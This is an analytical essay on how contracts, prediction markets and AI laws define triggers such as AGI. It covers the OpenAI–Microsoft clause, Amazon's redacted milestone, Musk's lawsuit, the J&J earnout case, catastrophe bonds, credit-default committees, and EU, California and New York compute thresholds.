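Until AGI, Microsoft's rights were exclusive, and only its cloud service, Azure, could offer OpenAI's models to outside programmers. OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The columnist M.G. Siegler puts that share at 20%, and GeekWire reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion. If the share applied to all of it, OpenAI owed Microsoft at least $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day. OpenAI therefore had a reason to press for a quick ruling, while Microsoft had a reason to ask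 the panel for more tests.

Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first. The announcement counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so OpenAI might have gained from labeling a model as internal. After a finding of AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to a model that OpenAI meant to sell, but might lose its rights to the same model if OpenAI kept it for its own researchers. The announcement also excludes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from research. These provisions could have led to a long legal dispute over Microsoft's rights to an internal model, because the model would count as research but its weights would not.

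The announcement does not specify which definition of AGI the panel would apply, how many members it would have, who would appoint them, how strong the evidence had to be, how long a decision could take or whether a court could review it. Those are most of the questions that Aguilera Briones wants people to ask about any definition of AGI. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI built AGI but did not declare it, the announcement describes no way for Microsoft to request a ruling.

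The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own for the first time, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so "prior to AGI being declared", its models had to stay below certain compute thresholds. Microsoft might therefore one day have wanted to ask for a declaration. OpenAI said only that the thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. OpenAI had accepted the judgement of experts for its own models, but it relied on a numerical limit for Microsoft's. This meant OpenAI did not have to prove what Microsoft was trying to build, though it would still have needed a way to see how much computation Microsoft had used.

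Read literally, the announcement set two different triggers. Microsoft's compute limits lasted until AGI was declared, which OpenAI could do alone, while the revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, Microsoft could have argued that its own limits were gone while OpenAI still had to make payments. The full contract may well address this, but if it doesn't, OpenAI had a reason to be careful about declaring AGI too soon.

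### From "unchanged" to "independent"

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. In a joint statement published the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. The statement did not include the definition, so investors could not tell from it whether the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit test or something else was in force.

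The companies' next dispute was over the word "stateless". Microsoft's Azure was the exclusive cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which a program sends a request, gets an answer and the connection ends. Amazon and OpenAI were planning a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which would remember earlier work. That label put the product outside Microsoft's exclusive right. But a stateful service may still send stateless requests to the model underneath, and the joint statement said that any such requests would run on Azure. According to Siegler's *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, Microsoft threatened to sue over the Amazon deal, which apparently brought the companies closer to court than the term "AGI" ever had.

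OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter on 27 April by changing the contract again. According to OpenAI's announcement of the amendment (2026), OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total that neither company has published. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft will not pay OpenAI a revenue share.

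Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, as did The Verge. Siegler reads the amendment as a trade. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, where its competitor Anthropic was winning customers, and gave up the clause to do so. OpenAI also got a cap on its payments and, by his account, an end date a couple of years earlier. Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop, and kept a stake of about 27%, or slightly less after the new investment, so it would profit if OpenAI sold more through Amazon.

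Once the dates were in place, neither company gained or lost under the contract from a finding of AGI in any particular year. A date is a poor proxy for AGI, since the licence will end after 2032 whatever OpenAI has built by then. The parties were apparently content with that. Siegler found it hard to tell whether they expected AGI to arrive later or no longer thought it mattered to their business.

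Under the amendment, Azure gets OpenAI's products before any other cloud does, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what a product needs. Siegler noticed that the exception joins its two conditions with "and". If Microsoft cannot support a product but insists that it wants to, the exception does not seem to apply, and OpenAI may have to wait. He expects the companies to argue about it.

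### Amazon's secret milestone

Amazon bought its first $15 billion of OpenAI shares outright. A separate agreement, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator, covered the other $35 billion. Amazon had to buy these remaining shares if OpenAI prepared to list on a stock exchange or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The definition of that event is redacted in the public copy, which shows only "means [***]".

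Under the visible clauses, OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the triggering event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Either company could take a dispute to a Delaware court, without a jury. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, so the agreement treats both companies as its authors. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

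GeekWire reports that The Verge and others speculated that the hidden event was the arrival of AGI. Altman seemed to rule this out in a television interview on the day of the announcement, saying, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Microsoft's rights would have stopped at AGI, while the milestone in the Amazon agreement would have triggered a payment, so his statement is literally true even if that milestone was AGI. He may have been speaking loosely and meant that AGI played no part in the deal, which would fit OpenAI's decision two months later to remove AGI from the Microsoft contract.

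If the milestone was AGI, a wrong finding would have had milder consequences than in Microsoft's case. Microsoft stood to lose a licence, whereas Amazon would have received shares at a price it had already accepted, fixed except for adjustments for events such as share splits. Amazon would have been glad to buy if OpenAI's value had risen, but if it had fallen, Amazon would have wanted to show that the milestone had not been met and wait for the commitment to expire.

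By the beginning of August 2026, Amazon had paid all of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, and that it did not disclose in its filing which milestones released the money. The agreement also let Amazon buy "all or any portion" of the shares at any time before a listing, "in its sole discretion", so the payments do not show that OpenAI had reached the secret milestone.

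The two instalments fit that option better because a Mandatory Funding Event obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, and the first payment covered only about two-fifths of them. The milestone could explain the second payment, which covered the rest. It could also explain both payments if regulators had at first allowed only part of the purchase, or if the redacted words after the obligation permitted instalments. The payments therefore show that Amazon wanted the shares or had to buy them, but they are not evidence of how capable OpenAI's models were.

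### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. His 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, alleged that the company had reached "the threshold of AGI" and then kept the technology proprietary for profit. The complaint's main example was GPT-4, which Hendrycks and colleagues later scored at 27 out of 100.

Musk's complaint quoted Microsoft's own scientists, who wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They were writing about research, but Musk's lawyers used the sentence against OpenAI and Microsoft in a claim about the meaning of a contract term. It was weak evidence, because the scientists had called the system incomplete. Microsoft's licence would end if OpenAI's board decided that it had reached AGI. If GPT-4 had been AGI, it would have been doubtful whether a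 licence for "pre-AGI" technology covered it.

Musk was not a party to the Microsoft contract, so he probably could not have asked a court to enforce it. His argument was about promises he believed OpenAI had made to him and to the public. In May 2023, while his lawyer was preparing to review OpenAI's documents, he wrote that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", which the clause was supposed to prevent. Amazon's 2026 agreement explicitly states that only its two parties may enforce it.

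When the case reached a jury in the spring of 2026, it was about charity law. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Musk's claim that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that it was not "a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The Information called AGI the elephant in the courtroom because nobody examined it, although everyone mentioned it.

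The definitions in the case had also become looser. OpenAI's court filing of April 2025 describes AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", dropping "highly autonomous", "most" and "economically valuable" from the charter's wording. Read literally, the new wording could cover a pocket calculator, which outperforms humans at arithmetic. Musk was inconsistent too. In March 2026 he posted that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI", though he had previously argued that OpenAI made it in 2023.

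In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The court dismissed his claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust, as Fortune (2026) reported. Musk had asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's new structure. The jury did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, and probably would not have done so even if Musk had won, because it could have found that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose without judging what any model could do.

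### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, contains another commitment that depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but according to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better than even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

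This trigger comes earlier than the one in the Microsoft contract, because it depends on a forecast about AGI rather than on AGI itself. It's also easier to avoid, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values. In 2017 Brockman and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". With that opinion of its main competitor, OpenAI could keep competing and say that the promise did not cover DeepMind.

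No rival signed the charter or paid for the promise, so it's hard to see who could enforce it. The promise may still have influenced OpenAI's staff, who could hold their managers to it in ways a court could not. A claim that OpenAI has already built AGI would weaken the promise further, since no other project could then build AGI first.

### Brockman's "AGI era"

Brockman made something close to that claim on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that he told reporters, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. She gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is even looser than the 2019 wording. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said at the same briefing that the term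 was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thinks the end of the AGI clause explains OpenAI's remark about AGI. Once no contract depended on it, AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could use freely. Under the October 2025 terms, the same remark might have counted as a declaration of AGI. OpenAI would then have had to defend it before a panel, with results such as Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench among the evidence.

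The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Astra was much better than the models OpenAI had while the clause was in force, and Brockman may have said that AGI had arrived because he had come to believe it. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what he would have said about Astra under the old contract, or what OpenAI's executives privately thought of earlier models.

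OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI for almost seven years and never did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a party will announce AGI as soon as it gains from doing so. For most of that time, its models were plainly too weak to meet the definition. It also depended on Microsoft for money, computers and, in 2025, consent to its new structure, so it could have lost more from a disputed declaration than the licence was worth. OpenAI got more out of the clause by trading it away. In October 2025 and April 2026, it gave up parts of the clause in deals that also gave it a new corporate structure and the freedom to sell through other cloud providers. The clause's vagueness may even have helped OpenAI, because Microsoft could never be sure that a declaration was far off. This is an inference from two deals that covered many other things, and a single contract can't show how other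 companies would behave.

OpenAI's Aidan Clark also told reporters at the launch that Astra was the company's first release for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training. Siegler considers this kind of recursive self-improvement arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI. A contract triggered by such self-improvement would have to specify how much of the work the models must do and who checks the training records, which only the developer holds.

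## How do other contracts handle events that are hard to define?

Company buyers, insurers and lenders have for decades made payments depend on uncertain events, and courts have ruled on many of their disputes. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with two such contracts. Catastrophe bonds moved toward measured triggers after bitter disputes over vague ones. Biotech mergers usually rely on triggers that leave little to debate, such as approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a set date. Even so, the largest award of this kind in Delaware, whose law governs many American mergers, came from a dispute in which both sides agreed that the FDA clearances had never arrived.

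### The sale of Auris Health

When a buyer and a seller disagree about what a company is worth, the buyer can promise to pay part of the price later, if the company reaches agreed milestones. Lawyers call this an earnout. A seller who sees an 80% chance of reaching a milestone that pays $100 million values the promise at $80 million, while a buyer who sees a 40% chance expects it to cost $40 million, so both can think they have a good deal. But the buyer then owns the company and runs the project that determines whether it has to pay.

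Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for meeting ten milestones, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). J&J would owe $400 million for one of these milestones if a robot called iPlatform obtained "510(k) premarket notification" for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021. The 510(k) process is the FDA's quick route for devices that closely resemble one already on the market.

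Auris worried that J&J would favour Verb, a robot it was already developing. The contract therefore required J&J to give Auris's robots the effort it usually gave its own "priority medical device products". It also barred J&J from acting "with the intention of avoiding" a payment, and from considering the cost of a payment when it made decisions.

Within days of the sale, J&J set iPlatform against Verb in an internal contest, Project Manhattan. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to get an early prototype ready for seven difficult operations. iPlatform won, and J&J then merged the two programmes and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, although it had forecast that this would cause a delay of a year. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer answered that the figures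 improved once he considered what would happen to the milestone payments. In April 2020 J&J wrote the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of about $984 million. It had abandoned iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders, and in 2024 the trial judge found that J&J had broken its promise of effort. She could not know whether the FDA would have cleared iPlatform if J&J had tried properly. She therefore multiplied each missed payment by the chance of success that the parties had seen when they signed, which was 75% for the $400 million milestone and 80% for five others worth $150 million each:

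0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $900 million

She added about $61 million for fraud. J&J's chief executive had described a separate $100 million milestone as almost certain, although the company knew that a patient had died in a study the milestone depended on and that the FDA was investigating. With interest, the award came to just over $1 billion.

In January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld most of this but removed the $300 million for the first milestone. A few months after the sale, the FDA had decided that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer get their first clearance through the 510(k) route and would need to use another, called De Novo. The trial judge had found that the change made little practical difference and had treated the two routes as equivalent. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contract repeatedly named 510(k) instead of referring to regulatory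 approval in general. The parties could also have provided for the change, since the FDA had announced its plans three months before they signed. The other five milestones survived because a robot with De Novo clearance could serve as its own precedent for later 510(k) applications.

The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders. It came more than five years after Fortis sued. By then, the two sides had produced 1.5 million documents and called 32 witnesses.

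A contract that names ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness as one that names 510(k). If a harder test replaces ARC-AGI-3, a court may well decide that the parties should have foreseen this, since AI tests often go out of date. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) passes on advice for drafters to consider what happens if a regulator eliminates, replaces or modifies the approval they name, even if that seems unlikely.

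### When one party controls the event

The effort clause worked for Auris because the court could compare J&J's efforts on Auris's robot with its efforts on another. Both sides recognized one other J&J robot, an orthopaedic one called Velys, as a "priority" device, and J&J had given that team tight deadlines and cash bonuses for quick clearance. If J&J had only promised "reasonable efforts", the judge would have had to decide what a reasonable company does with a surgical robot. An AI developer could similarly promise a partner's project the same staff and computing power as its own leading model, and its internal records would show whether it kept the promise.

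A duty of effort protects a party that is waiting for an event, as Auris's shareholders were. Microsoft had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Delaware law offers protection in that situation through the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every contract there, even if unwritten.

In *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, an old Delaware Supreme Court case, an underwriter had the right to cancel a sale whenever, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court held that even absolute discretion had to be exercised honestly. On that reasoning, a board with the sole power to declare AGI could not declare it merely to escape a licence while believing that its models were nowhere near AGI. But the other party would have to prove what the board believed. With a definition as loose as "most economically valuable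 work", directors could sincerely conclude that they had reached AGI even when that conclusion would make their company a great deal of money.

Good faith does much less to protect a party that overlooked something in the wording. Glaxo had agreed to pay royalties for as long as certain patent claims remained valid, and the contract's definition of a valid claim excluded any that had been "disclaimed" (given up). Glaxo gave up a key patent and stopped paying. The court allowed this because the definition plainly mentioned disclaimers and the other party could have asked for a restriction during negotiations.

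In another case, a partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the licences that existed at the time. The regulator later created a new class of licence for mobile communications, and the court refused to extend the promise to it. A promise not to build competing "large language models" would probably have the same problem if developers moved to another kind of system that did the same work.

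### Wind speed and actual loss

An insurer that fears a large hurricane can sell a catastrophe bond. Investors put up money and earn interest on it, but if a hurricane meets the bond's trigger, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. The trigger can be the insurer's own loss, which is what the insurer cares about. But adding up claims takes months or years, and investors may question whether the bond covers those claims. One reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) fought its bondholders in court for five years over a 2008 hurricane, according to Reuters.

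The alternative is to measure the event itself, for example by recording the wind speed at a named weather station or the magnitude of an earthquake within a marked area. The parties have a result within days, and neither has to trust the other's accounts. The drawback is basis risk, the insurers' term for the chance that the measurement will not match the loss.

Suppose a $100 million bond pays out in full if the wind at a city's airport reaches 180 kilometres an hour. The table compares this bond with one that covers the insurer's actual loss up to the same amount.

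| Storm | Wind at the airport | Insurer's loss | Loss-based bond pays | Wind-based bond pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hit on the city | 195 km/h | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Worst winds in the suburbs | 175 km/h | $90 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Worst winds at the airport and over farmland | 185 km/h | $15 million | $15 million | $100 million |

Over the three storms, the wind-based bond pays $200 million and the loss-based one pays $205 million. The similar totals make the threshold look well chosen, but an insurer could still have gone bankrupt after the second storm.

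A sliding scale reduces the mismatch. If the bond pays $2.5 million for each kilometre an hour above 160, up to $100 million, the three payments are $87.5 million, $37.5 million and $62.5 million. The average error falls from about $58 million to $37.5 million. A dispute over whether the instrument was off by one kilometre an hour is also worth only $2.5 million, whereas at the threshold of the all-or-nothing trigger it would be worth the whole bond. The AGI clause was closer to an all-or-nothing trigger, since a single finding would have ended Microsoft's licence.

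Measured triggers work for hurricane insurance because neither party can change the wind. Replacing "AGI" with a test score gives a contract the same speed and clarity, but one party trains the system being tested and may also run the test, so that party can influence the result.

### A committee that rules on defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower has a "credit event", such as a missed payment or a forced change in the terms of its debt. Thousands of contracts may refer to the same borrower, so inconsistent rulings would be costly. Since 2009, committees organized through the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, have decided for the whole market whether a credit event has occurred.

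A full committee has fifteen voting members, ten from banks that deal in the swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling that a credit event has occurred needs twelve votes, or 80%, so the ten banks can't force a ruling on their own, and any four members can block one. If the committee can't reach the required majority, the question goes to three outside reviewers.

The committee's members often hold the contracts they rule on. This is hard to avoid, because the firms that understand the market are the ones that trade in it. The committee publishes each member's vote, which at least lets others look for a pattern of self-interested voting. A panel ruling on AGI would have a similar problem, since many of the people best able to judge a leading model work for its developer or a competitor, or own shares in the developer.

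The most closely watched test of this system was Greece's debt restructuring in early 2012. The government was preparing to replace its bonds with new ones worth much less, and European officials wanted to present the exchange as voluntary. This mattered because a restructuring counted as a credit event only if it bound all the bondholders. On 1 March, the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had yet occurred. Critics asked what the insurance was for if investors could lose more than half their money without a payout. On 9 March, after Greece had used a new law to impose the exchange on holders who had refused it, the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred. An auction then valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of protection paid the other 78.5%.

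Both rulings followed the wording. The delay upset many investors, but the rule did separate a voluntary exchange from a forced one. Greece's exchange no longer counted as voluntary once Greece had forced people to take part.

A committee helps less when someone causes the event on purpose. In 2018 the American homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds that its own subsidiary held, in return for cheap financing from a fund that had bought default protection on the company. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, but missing it would have met the definition of a credit event. A fund on the other side of the trade sued, and after a settlement Hovnanian paid the interest before the grace period ran out. The trade body's standard terms had depended only on whether money arrived on time. In 2019 it added a judgement about causes, so that a missed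 payment counts only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the borrower's finances.

### Experts and arbitrators

If two companies don't want a court to decide whether a trigger has occurred, they can name an outsider as either an arbitrator or an expert. An arbitrator acts as a private judge, hears both sides and can rule on the law as well as the facts. An expert answers a specific question from specialist knowledge, often without a hearing. For instance, after a company is sold, an accountant may settle how much cash it had on the closing date.

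Courts rarely overturn arbitrators' decisions. Under US federal law, a judge can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias, an unfair procedure or a decision outside the arbitrator's powers, but not for an ordinary mistake. English law also allows some appeals on points of law, unless the parties have excluded them. Most countries have signed a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign awards.

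How closely a court will review an expert's decision depends mainly on the contract. If the parties agreed that the decision would be final, English judges generally uphold it even when they think it is wrong, as long as the expert answered the question the parties asked. In the United States, the Delaware Court of Chancery has held that an expert's authority normally covers only the specific factual dispute, so the judge decides what the contract means. The 1958 New York Convention on arbitration awards does not cover experts' decisions, so a winner who isn't paid may have to sue for breach of contract.

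An expert could easily decide whether a model scored 95% on a named test with a named harness. To decide whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", someone first has to decide what "most" means. If the contract leaves that to a judge, the parties may spend years in court before the expert can begin. When OpenAI announced its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, it promised an "expert panel" but did not state whether the panel's members would act as experts in this sense or as arbitrators.

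### Bets on an announcement

Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and two of the largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, have offered contracts on AGI. To avoid defining AGI, the two markets base the outcome on whether a company announces it.

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI has the strictest wording. The rules appear in *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a digital wallet that offers the contract. A company must officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. Kalshi checks the announcement against company statements, securities filings and a list of news organizations. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the much shorter rules for Kalshi's separate contract on OpenAI. That contract pays if OpenAI "announces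 that they have attained AGI", and OpenAI is the only source.

Polymarket's wording is looser. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, the contract pays if OpenAI or "an official representative" announces that it has created AGI by the end of 2026. Official information comes first, but "a consensus of credible reporting" can also settle the contract. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the rules provide no way of resolving disagreements between sources.

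Kalshi settles its own contracts, while Polymarket uses a system called UMA. An approved user proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. The answer stands unless someone challenges it in time. If the challenge continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote. Those voters may have bet on the outcome, just as the banks on a default committee may hold the swaps.

The statements of September 2026 fit these contracts badly. A trader who had bet on Yes at Polymarket could have made a reasonable case, because Greg Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is surely an official representative, and headlines reported that he had declared AGI. But Brockman's "I think we're there" was tentative. Rakt (2026), in *L’intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique*, reported it as his personal view, and Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, wrote that executives thought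 the release "could mark the moment". Under Kalshi's strict wording, these statements would probably lead to a No resolution.

Jensen Huang's declaration was more definite, but *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he was talking about OpenAI's model. Kalshi's rules require a company to announce its own achievement, and Huang does not represent OpenAI, so his post shouldn't settle any of the three contracts.

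It isn't clear whether any of this led to a formal dispute. Sam Altman had already made a similar remark, saying "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, according to Reuters. Polymarket traders still put the chance of an announcement at only 12% in early June 2026, so they either did not regard his comment as an announcement or thought it had come too early to count. Few had much reason to dispute the wording, because they had traded only about $78,000 on the contract by then. The 2024 version, which resolved to No, had drawn $907,000, according to Polycoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*.

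If people bet larger sums, who makes the announcement would matter more than the wording. Employees of an AI company could bet before a launch and profit from a sentence in the press release. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information, and that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. Kalshi's rules forbid anyone with such information from trading, but enforcing them requires finding out who had it.

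A market can use a test score instead of relying on an announcement. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the ten-part score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, and counts AGI as having arrived when a system scores above 95. The market's page gives GPT-5 a score of 58, but the published components add up to 57. A one-point difference doesn't matter at that level, but it could decide the bet at 95. Traders can also bet on what will happen before AGI arrives, and one option is that OpenAI announces AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft". That agreement has had no provision for such an announcement since April 2026.

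## Where do AI laws draw their lines?

Two companies can define AGI however they like because nobody else has to apply their definition, but a legislature writes for every developer it can reach, including some that would rather avoid the law. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York describe "general-purpose" or "frontier" models instead of defining AGI, then use training compute, and sometimes revenue, to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

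| Law | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Significant generality", for which the guidelines use 10^23 FLOP | Documentation and a copyright policy | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
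| California, frontier developers | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| California, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework as well | In force |
| New York, as amended | The same two tiers as California | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement for the upper tier | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

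### What counts as general in the EU

The EU first drafted its AI Act around particular uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. When large language models, which had no single use, became popular in late 2022, the EU felt pressure to add rules for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024). The paper also points out that the Act never defines "AI model", although all these rules depend on the term. The Act does distinguish models from systems. For example, GPT-4 was a model, and ChatGPT was a system that OpenAI built around it. The compute thresholds apply to the model, so they don't account for the harness around it, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

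Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is about as vague as OpenAI's charter. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it will interpret the definition. They conclude that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and offer a proxy instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

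The written definition overrides the compute threshold in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is above the threshold but isn't general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can count if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

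### Presuming risk, and arguing against it

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed this threshold or will cross it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

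With its notification, a developer may argue that its model is an exception. It can submit test results, or forecasts of them, to show that the model falls short of the most advanced models. It can't rely on its own safety measures, because the Commission regards those as ways to manage a risk the model still has. The developer bears the burden of proof and must comply with the heavier duties while the Commission decides. If it wins, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially. START I's presumption about large aircraft worked in much the same way, since under both rules the party that has the information loses by withholding it.

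In the EU test, unlike START I's, the legal standard rises as models improve, while the numerical threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone amends it. The standard rises because, according to the guidelines, "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. A model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train would have been among the leaders in 2023. A developer that trained one with the same methods today would still have to notify the Commission, but would have a good case for an exemption.

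The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. Designation is the Act's remedy for models that the threshold misses, and it isn't well developed yet. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that an internal document had moved the designation criteria down the Commission's list of priorities for the year.

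These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August.

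### When a modified model becomes a new one

Many companies adapt a model that another company built. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider in its own right if its changes take more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. In effect, a company becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than about a third as much data as the original was trained on.

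If a company modifying a model can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knew this could use about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP before it became a provider, five times as much as a company that didn't. A developer that kept this total secret would therefore leave customers who couldn't estimate it with the stricter limit.

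The final guidelines make clear that the one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. Everything the original developer does after the main training run belongs to the same model. The EU avoids most disputes over new version numbers by asking which training run a version came from.

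### California, New York and Congress

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, since these might be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the larger figure survived in state law.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), adopted that September, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count toward the total. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with that much compute. The developer must then publish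 basic facts about each model it releases and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its plan for handling catastrophic risks. Revenue is a rough measure of whether a developer can afford to comply, but a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales could train a model using well over 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties. The test counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

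California also covers models that a developer never sells. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's definition excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, although the Commission treats internal use as a market release if it is essential to a product or service for others. A laboratory that used a very capable model only to design its successor might therefore have duties under California law before it had any under EU law.

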